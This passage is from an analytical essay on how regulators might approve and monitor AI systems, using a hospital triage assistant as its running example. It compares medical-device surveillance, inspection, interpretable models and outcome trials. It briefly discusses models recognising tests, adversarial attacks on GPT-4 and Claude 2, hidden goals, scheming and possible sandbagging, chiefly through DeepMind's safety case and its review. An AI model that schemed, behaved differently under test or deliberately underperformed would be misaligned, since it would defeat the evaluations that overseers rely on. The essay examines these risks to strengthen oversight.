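*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the most quoted figure. It found that the public approval documents of 62 out of 692 AI devices (9.0%) contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Dolin and colleagues cite this as the share of devices with a surveillance *plan*, but a company may have a plan that the public document doesn't mention or that involves no prospective study. The 9% therefore shows how little the public can find out, and is weaker evidence about how many companies monitor their products.

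Newer counts measure other things, so they don't show whether the 9% has improved. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) came with an agreed plan for future changes. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 devices. The FDA's list had grown to 1,614 authorisations by June 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*.

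Incident reports don't fill the gap. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no report for 826 of their 903 devices. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices, so neither source contained a warning for about half of the devices recalled. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days.

The reports that do exist can be wrong. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had a language model reclassify 1,841 reports on AI devices, and it disagreed with the manufacturer about the type of event in 119 of them. In a sample of disputed codes, human reviewers preferred the model's choice of event type 88% of the time when they had a preference. In one case, a patient had stopped breathing in a scanner and died, but the manufacturer had recorded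 an injury. Other mistakes overstated the harm, since the reviewers agreed that three events recorded as deaths should count as malfunctions.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% of devices, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or their failures may be harder to notice. For example, a broken pump is easier to recognize as a device failure than a clot that an AI assistant failed to flag, which looks like bad luck.

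### What the rules require

The main current and planned duties differ in what sets them off:

| Rule | What the maker must do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FDA incident reporting | Report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | Errors that nobody connects with the device |
| FDA change control plan (optional) | Test planned updates by an agreed method | Changes in patients, staff or guidelines |
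| EU AI Act, Article 72 (delayed) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Whatever the maker's plan leaves out |
| US crash reporting for automated vehicles | Report certain crashes in which automation was in use | Near misses, and the distance driven safely |

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer update a device without a new submission each time. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes outside the plan may still need a new submission.

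*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, a tool for diagnosing a lung disease, retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original sensitivity and specificity targets on patients who weren't in the training data, and do no worse than the old version in subgroups. This is a sensible regression test, but it shows only whether the new version is good enough on the day of release. A supplier's unannounced update to an underlying language model would be hard to fit into such a plan, because the manufacturer can't describe in advance a change it doesn't know about.

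The FDA's general monitoring duties for manufacturers are looser. A 2025 draft guidance, which *From Bench to Bedside* quotes, says manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". For generative AI, the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests periodic benchmarking, clinician review of samples, and monitoring for declining performance. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. The hospital's assistant would therefore either be among the first regulated devices of its kind or fall outside device rules. If it fell outside them, the hospital would have to write these monitoring duties into its contract.

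In Europe, Article 72 of the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to collect performance data under a written plan and check that the systems still comply with the Act. A July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the 2027 date might apply to the assistant, though a vendor could argue that a portal inbox isn't emergency care. European device law already requires clinical follow-up in proportion to a device's risks, but *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* found that, for the most part, nobody was systematically assessing how radiology AI performed after approval.

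Reporting of individual events is stricter for automated vehicles. Under a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, companies had to report serious crashes within five days if the automation was on shortly before impact. The public can learn about crashes that a company would prefer not to discuss. But the order doesn't require companies to report distance driven, so the reports alone can't show whether a car is getting safer. The reports also depend on the company's honesty. Cruise's early reports of the San Francisco collision left out that its taxi had dragged the woman, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

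The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for better monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this before but been reluctant to do it. This would be a bad trade for a single hospital that needs 14 weeks to notice a doubled miss rate. Twenty hospitals of the same size that pooled their results would see 400 emergencies a week and could notice the doubling within about a week. Pooling works only for changes that affect all the hospitals, such as a new model version. If the miss rate doubled at one hospital, the pooled rate would rise only from 2% to 2.1%, so each hospital would still need its own chart.

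## Should inspection be a condition of approval?

A hospital that needs 14 weeks to notice a doubled miss rate would want most of its evidence before the assistant goes live. Regulators can ask a developer for documents on how it built and tested the system, explanations of particular outputs for users, or access for outsiders to examine the model. People call all of these "transparency", but a developer can provide any one without the others. For example, a nurse may read that the assistant marked a message urgent because of a swollen calf, even though nobody outside the company has seen the weights.

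### What current rules ask for

Aviation regulators come closest to asking how a model learned. EASA's guidelines treat learning assurance and explainability separately. Learning assurance is evidence that the developer controlled the training. It covers where the data came from, how people labelled it, and how the trained network performs on unseen inputs. This evidence partly replaces the traceability that neural networks lack. EASA justifies the approach in a summary by saying that a learned model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and training behind it. Explainability covers what users, operators and authorities need to know about the system's purpose and limits.

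These requirements are still proposals. EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to particular areas of aviation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the evidence required would depend on how much authority an AI system has and on its effect on safety.

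In American medicine, whether clinicians can check the basis for software's advice affects whether the software is regulated as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is not a device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. To meet this criterion, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that the developer disclose the inputs, describe in plain language how it built and validated the algorithm, and point out missing or unexpected patient data. One of FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It counts as a device because the clinician can't see exactly which inputs it considers, whether its results would generalise, or which variables influenced the recommendation. If the developer disclosed all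 this, the tool might not be regulated as a device.

FDA would probably still regulate the hospital's assistant as a device, however well it explained its labels. FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output. It lists alerts for stroke and sepsis among the devices it regulates. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A decision based on a label that means "read this today" very likely counts.

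Neither route involves a routine examination of the model's weights. A developer can also meet the demand for explanations with a list of influential variables that doesn't reflect how the model produced its output. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but that would show only whether clinicians understand the list.

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping in cars, the manufacturer gives the approval authority a description of the system and its safety concept. The manufacturer keeps its confidential analyses on its own premises, where the authority can inspect them. The authority then runs tests to check the manufacturer's claims. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) notes that a federal review proposed in January 2025 for some automated vehicles would be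 voluntary.

American banking supervisors have expected banks to understand their models since at least 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies in April, keeps that principle but leaves banks considerable freedom. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it, and validation includes a check of "conceptual soundness", meaning the model's design, assumptions and data. If reviewing the underlying theory isn't practical, a bank can use interpretability measures *or* compare the model with others, so it can complete the check without inspecting the model's internals. A bank that buys a model should understand its design and development data even if the vendor withholds the code.

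However, the guidance isn't binding, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. For now, a bank has more specific guidance for a simple credit-scoring formula than for a language model. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information on these newer systems. A separate law, not this guidance, requires American lenders to give customers specific reasons when they refuse credit.

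The EU's AI Act has the clearest provision on access. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, developers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation before they sell them, and give the organisations that use them enough information to interpret the outputs. An outside body assessing a system can demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking. For many high-risk uses, however, developers assess their own compliance. The hospital's assistant might need an outside assessment if it counts as a medical device, but not if it counts only as a tool for emergency triage. These duties now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

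| Rule | Documents | Explanations | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA proposal | Data, training and tests | For users, operators and authorities | Through the developer's evidence |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Summary of development and validation | A basis the clinician can review | None |
| UN Regulation 157 | Safety concept | Instructions for the driver | Confidential analyses, on site |
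| US bank guidance | Design, data and tests | None for customers | Optional |
| EU AI Act | Technical file | Enough to interpret outputs | Last resort, in some assessments |

A rule that made inspection of a model's internals a normal condition of approval would therefore be new in all these sectors.

### Requiring inspection when the stakes are high

Casper and colleagues argue that audits meant to provide more scrutiny need more access to the system. Their evidence can support an argument for mandatory inspection of high-stakes systems. Output tests can't rule out rare failures without an impractical number of cases, and they can't distinguish between two systems that get the same score for different reasons. An inspector with access to a model's gradients can search directly for the inputs that cause the worst failures. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found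 by running such a search on an open model and reusing the results. Withstanding this search is better evidence of a system's robustness than withstanding inputs chosen by guesswork. An inspector who can fine-tune the model may also find abilities that the developer's safety training has suppressed but not removed.

Developers' need for secrecy is a weak objection to inspection, because other industries have found ways to protect their secrets when outsiders inspect them. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts and laws that punish leaks. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor may be less likely than a departing employee to take a developer's methods to a competitor.

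The weakness of such a condition is that inspections can be inaccurate, so it matters a lot whether developers must *allow* an inspection or *pass* one. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 systems had a hidden shortcut. An inspector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would block 240 of them, along with 70 sound systems. One with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity would block 120 flawed systems and 280 sound ones. With the less accurate inspector, requiring developers to pass would be worthwhile only if a flawed system did at least 2.3 times as much harm as a sound one did good. That threshold falls to 0.3 with the more accurate inspector.

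Nobody knows which inspector is more realistic for large language models. In the experiments with planted flaws, good questioning often worked better than tools that examine the internals. Both points make a pass-or-fail rule hard to defend for now. A duty to allow inspection is easier to defend, because a regulator can give a doubtful finding little weight, and a record of inspections and later failures would eventually show how often inspections are wrong.

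### Using models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use models people can read for high-stakes decisions, which would often remove the need to choose between inspecting a black box and trusting it. She objects to explaining a black box afterwards because a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are.

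Her other main claim is that readable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, or nearly so, at least when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age or blood pressure. Many models usually fit such data about equally well, so at least one of them may well be simple. In her best-known example, a few rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. Konrad and colleagues cite a separate study in which COMPAS did no better than a model with two features. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, which they could read as a set of graphs, was also slightly more accurate than random forests.

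Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require anyone who introduces a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

The ban would settle the pneumonia case but might not settle the hospital's. A patient's message isn't a row of meaningful facts, and in Zhou and Li's comparison the best language model scored higher, though not conclusively, than the best conventionally trained classifier, which may not have been readable either. The milder rule would still help. If a list of warning phrases caught 95% of emergencies and the assistant caught 97%, the hospital might reasonably choose the list, because a nurse can read it and add "muddled since breakfast" herself. Without comparing the two, the hospital wouldn't know how much accuracy it gained by using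 an assistant its staff couldn't read.

### Relying on demonstrated outcomes

Also in 2019, the philosopher Alex John London reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone found out how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know how lithium stabilises mood. They accept these drugs because studies show what happens to patients who take them. London argues that regulators should hold AI to the same standard and approve a system for the particular task on which its developer has shown it to be accurate and reliable.

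The strongest support for this comes from cases in which doctors thought they understood the mechanism. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors gave patients drugs that suppressed them. In a large randomised trial, the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but two of them more than doubled the death rate compared with a placebo. An inspector who finds a medically sensible mechanism inside the hospital's assistant could be wrong in a similar way.

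Drugs differ from AI systems in some important ways, though. A tablet keeps the same composition after its trial, while a supplier can change a language model overnight. The web forms an AI system uses can also change faster than the body a drug acts on. A trial at the hospital would have approved the phone-number assistant, but the result would have stopped applying as soon as the portal changed. Drug regulators also consider more than outcomes, since they want to see a drug's chemistry and the toxicity studies before a company tests it on people.

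London's position is also stricter than it may sound. Few cleared AI devices have a registered trial, so a regulator who applied the comparison with drugs would require far more trials than regulators do now.

### The open-box fallacy

Konrad and colleagues use "open-box principle" for the claim that understanding a model's mechanism provides useful evidence about whether to deploy it. They use "open-box fallacy" for treating that understanding as the decisive condition for deployment, and they support the distinction with three premises.

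*A model's ability varies between similar tasks.* In a field experiment with consultants, AI improved their work on many tasks. On one task that was too hard for the model, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. The experiment used a model from 2023. Newer models can handle harder tasks, but some tasks are probably still too hard for them. Konrad and colleagues conclude that regulators should approve a particular use and not a model in general. This seems right, but it doesn't count against inspection. Inspectors can also examine how a model handles a particular use, and a high test score on one task is no more likely than an inspection finding to apply to another task.

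The premise most relevant to whether inspection is necessary is that institutions license experts without knowing how their minds work.

*Understanding a model doesn't guarantee that anyone can correct it.* Konrad and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues' experiment, in which most attempts to correct a triage model failed, and a study in which prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. However, a regulator only needs to detect a flaw to refuse approval, not repair it. For that purpose, Basu and colleagues' experiment gives some support to inspection, because their probe detected hazards that the model's answers missed.

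Konrad and colleagues also acknowledge problems with output tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. If models can recognise tests, regulators have more reason to want other evidence.

Konrad and colleagues disagree with Casper and colleagues less than the title suggests. They accept that inspection is necessary where it is the only reliable signal, as it may be for hidden objectives, and Casper and colleagues don't claim that inspection should decide everything. The two groups disagree mainly about systems whose outputs people can check, such as the hospital's assistant, for which Konrad and colleagues think inspection is unnecessary.

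### Is a model like a surgeon?

A licensing board judges a surgeon by her training, exams and supervised operations, without needing a theory of how she thinks, and it can take her licence away if too many patients come to harm. Konrad and colleagues think that demanding mechanistic understanding holds AI to a different standard from the one society applies to people. They stress that they are comparing the institutions around the surgeon and the model, not the two minds.

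The comparison with surgeons fails in several ways. An exam works for surgeons partly because examiners know a great deal about people in general. Someone who can explain the signs of a stroke will almost certainly recognise them in a message from a patient's son. The hospital's AI assistant might explain the signs correctly in an exam and still miss them in the son's message, so the same exam result is weaker evidence that it will recognise a stroke in practice.

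A bad surgeon harms only her own patients, but if 500 hospitals use the same model, all 500 may make the same mistake in the same week. A surgeon who fears losing her licence will also take more care, while the threat of withdrawing a model's approval can influence only the people who build and sell it.

Boards also have no useful way to inspect a surgeon's thinking, so their not requiring it proves little. Where a useful internal test exists, regulators often do require it. Airline pilots must pass regular heart and eyesight examinations, however well they fly, because a pilot with a failing heart may fly perfectly until the day it stops. The reason to look for a hidden shortcut in a model is much the same. But no internal test for language models is as well understood as an electrocardiogram. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which researchers had complete access to the parts of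 a simple microprocessor and applied the standard methods of neuroscience, but did not come to understand how it worked.

In other respects a model is easier to license than a person. A hospital can give the assistant 30,000 old messages in an afternoon, repeat each one ten times and change one detail at a time. No surgeon would agree to be tested that way. The analogy therefore supports approving some opaque systems, as long as regulators use this kind of testing instead of relying on a single exam.

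### Six conditions and the weakest one

In place of a test of understanding, Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions for each deployment. Applied to the hospital, they might look like this:

| Condition | Question | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much real use falls within the approved domain? | Share of messages that come from adults and are in English |
| Verifier strength | Can anyone check the outputs? | Nurses label a sample without seeing the assistant's labels |
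| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone notice failures and drift? | A CUSUM chart of missed emergencies |
| Accountability clarity | Who is responsible? | A named medical director |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | A number to call if a message goes unanswered |
| Revocation readiness | What would trigger a restriction or withdrawal? | A miss rate at which the nurse in charge switches it off |

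Each condition $i$ gets a score $v_i$ of 1 if the deployment meets it with enough documentation, and 0 if not. The overall result is the lowest score:

$$\text{VC}_{\min} = \min_i v_i.$$

If the hospital meets five of the six conditions but has no plan for switching the assistant off, its average score would be 83%, but the minimum would be zero and approval would be withheld. Using the minimum is sensible because good monitoring can't help patients if nobody has the authority to act on an alarm. Meeting all six conditions allows the institution to consider approval but doesn't oblige it to approve.

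With scores of 0 and 1, the rule amounts to "meet every condition", so the result depends almost entirely on who awards the scores and how strictly. Konrad and colleagues don't specify, for example, what share of messages has to fall within the approved domain. Inspecting the system's internals isn't one of the six conditions, so a deployment could meet them all without it. The phone-number assistant could meet all six until the portal changed. Good monitoring would then catch the problem, but only after some patients had waited.

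Konrad and colleagues also scored existing rules in five sectors as high, medium or low on each condition. Medicine and credit scored low on monitoring, employment on revocation, and autonomous systems on contestability, because a pedestrian has little chance to appeal. Criminal justice scored low on four of the six conditions. If "low" counted as zero, none of the five sectors would pass. But the scores are the researchers' own judgements, which they describe as illustrative, and they don't report whether independent raters would agree. Medicine's low score for monitoring also rests largely on the ambiguous 9% figure discussed in the previous section.

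### Combining the evidence in an assurance case

A regulator can consider evidence from both inspection and output tests in an assurance case, which AI developers usually call a safety case. This is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", reasons why a step might not hold.

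Suppose the hospital's main claim is that the assistant will miss very few emergencies next year. This needs at least two smaller claims: that it misses very few on messages like the old ones, and that it doesn't rely on a shortcut that might stop working. For each piece of evidence, a reviewer can ask how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Using the inspector's error rates from before, and comparing a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 with one of 1 in 200, the answers are:

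| Evidence | Few misses on messages like the old ones | No hidden shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| No misses among 600 old emergencies | 15 times as likely | Equally likely |
| Clean inspection | About equally likely | 4.5 times as likely |

Testing another 600 old emergencies would strengthen only the first claim. The main claim needs both, so a reviewer who sees the table can tell that the next month is better spent on the second. The hospital could also make its claim depend less on the inspection by weakening it, for instance by promising a new test before any change to the portal.

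Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, that used tests of behaviour to support a claim about the model's internals. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that scheming on this scale requires both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of the model's own circumstances. The model did poorly in tests of these abilities, so DeepMind concluded that it couldn't scheme successfully.

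*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of this argument by a team of six, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack stealth in use. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. The tests record behaviour on particular tasks, while the safety case requires that the model lack an internal ability. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.

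The review found problems that no inspection of the model would have fixed. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", or specified whether the system included tools and memory. It also assumed that severe harm under ordinary oversight would take exceptional stealth. Barrett and colleagues point to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, which involved no stealth. They want evidence about the company's processes and organisation as well as its model.

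For a regulator, this is good evidence that behavioural tests alone can leave a large gap in a safety case, but it is not evidence that inspection would have filled the gap, because the reviewers worked from published documents and did not examine the model. They also used a method that Bloomfield helped develop, and they cite his earlier work for the view that black-box tests can't justify high-stakes deployment on their own. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They chose not to publish numbers like those in the table above, because the likelihoods would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A hospital that fills in such a table should treat its own numbers with similar caution.

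### Where the verdicts differ

For some uses, it hardly matters which position one takes on requiring inspection. Everyone could accept a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot who is free to ignore them. But a learned autopilot whose failure would be catastrophic should currently be refused by everyone, because no trial could show that it fails as rarely as once in a billion hours, and no inspection is good enough to make up for that missing evidence.

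The positions disagree about uses that lie between these extremes:

| Use | Require inspection | Readable models | Demonstrated outcomes | Six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting deaths from pneumonia | Any model, after inspection | Only the readable one, which is as accurate | Whichever does best in a trial | Any model that meets all six |
| Refusing a loan | Any model, after inspection | A readable one, if as accurate | Any model that predicts defaults well | Only if applicants get reasons and can appeal |
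| Sorting patients' messages | Not until the developer allows access | A language model only if no readable one does as well | Yes, after a trial in hospitals | Yes, without access, if it meets all six |
| Running an AI agent that might have hidden goals | Not without access | No verdict, as no readable alternative exists | No, as a trial would be unsafe or uninformative | Not without inspection, if nothing else can detect them |

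Rudin's position seems the strongest for pneumonia, because the readable model is no less accurate and a doctor can correct it. For an agent that may have hidden goals, the positions that address this case nearly agree, but the available inspections may not be good enough to meet the requirements of any of them.

The hospital's assistant is the hardest case. Twenty hospitals that together see 400 emergencies a week could probably run a useful trial within a few months, while the developer might never agree to open its model for inspection. But the trial would test the assistant with today's portal, and an assistant that relied on phone numbers could pass. A regulator who bases approval on the trial should therefore at least require the hospitals to delete and change such details in their test messages, which they can do without the developer's permission.
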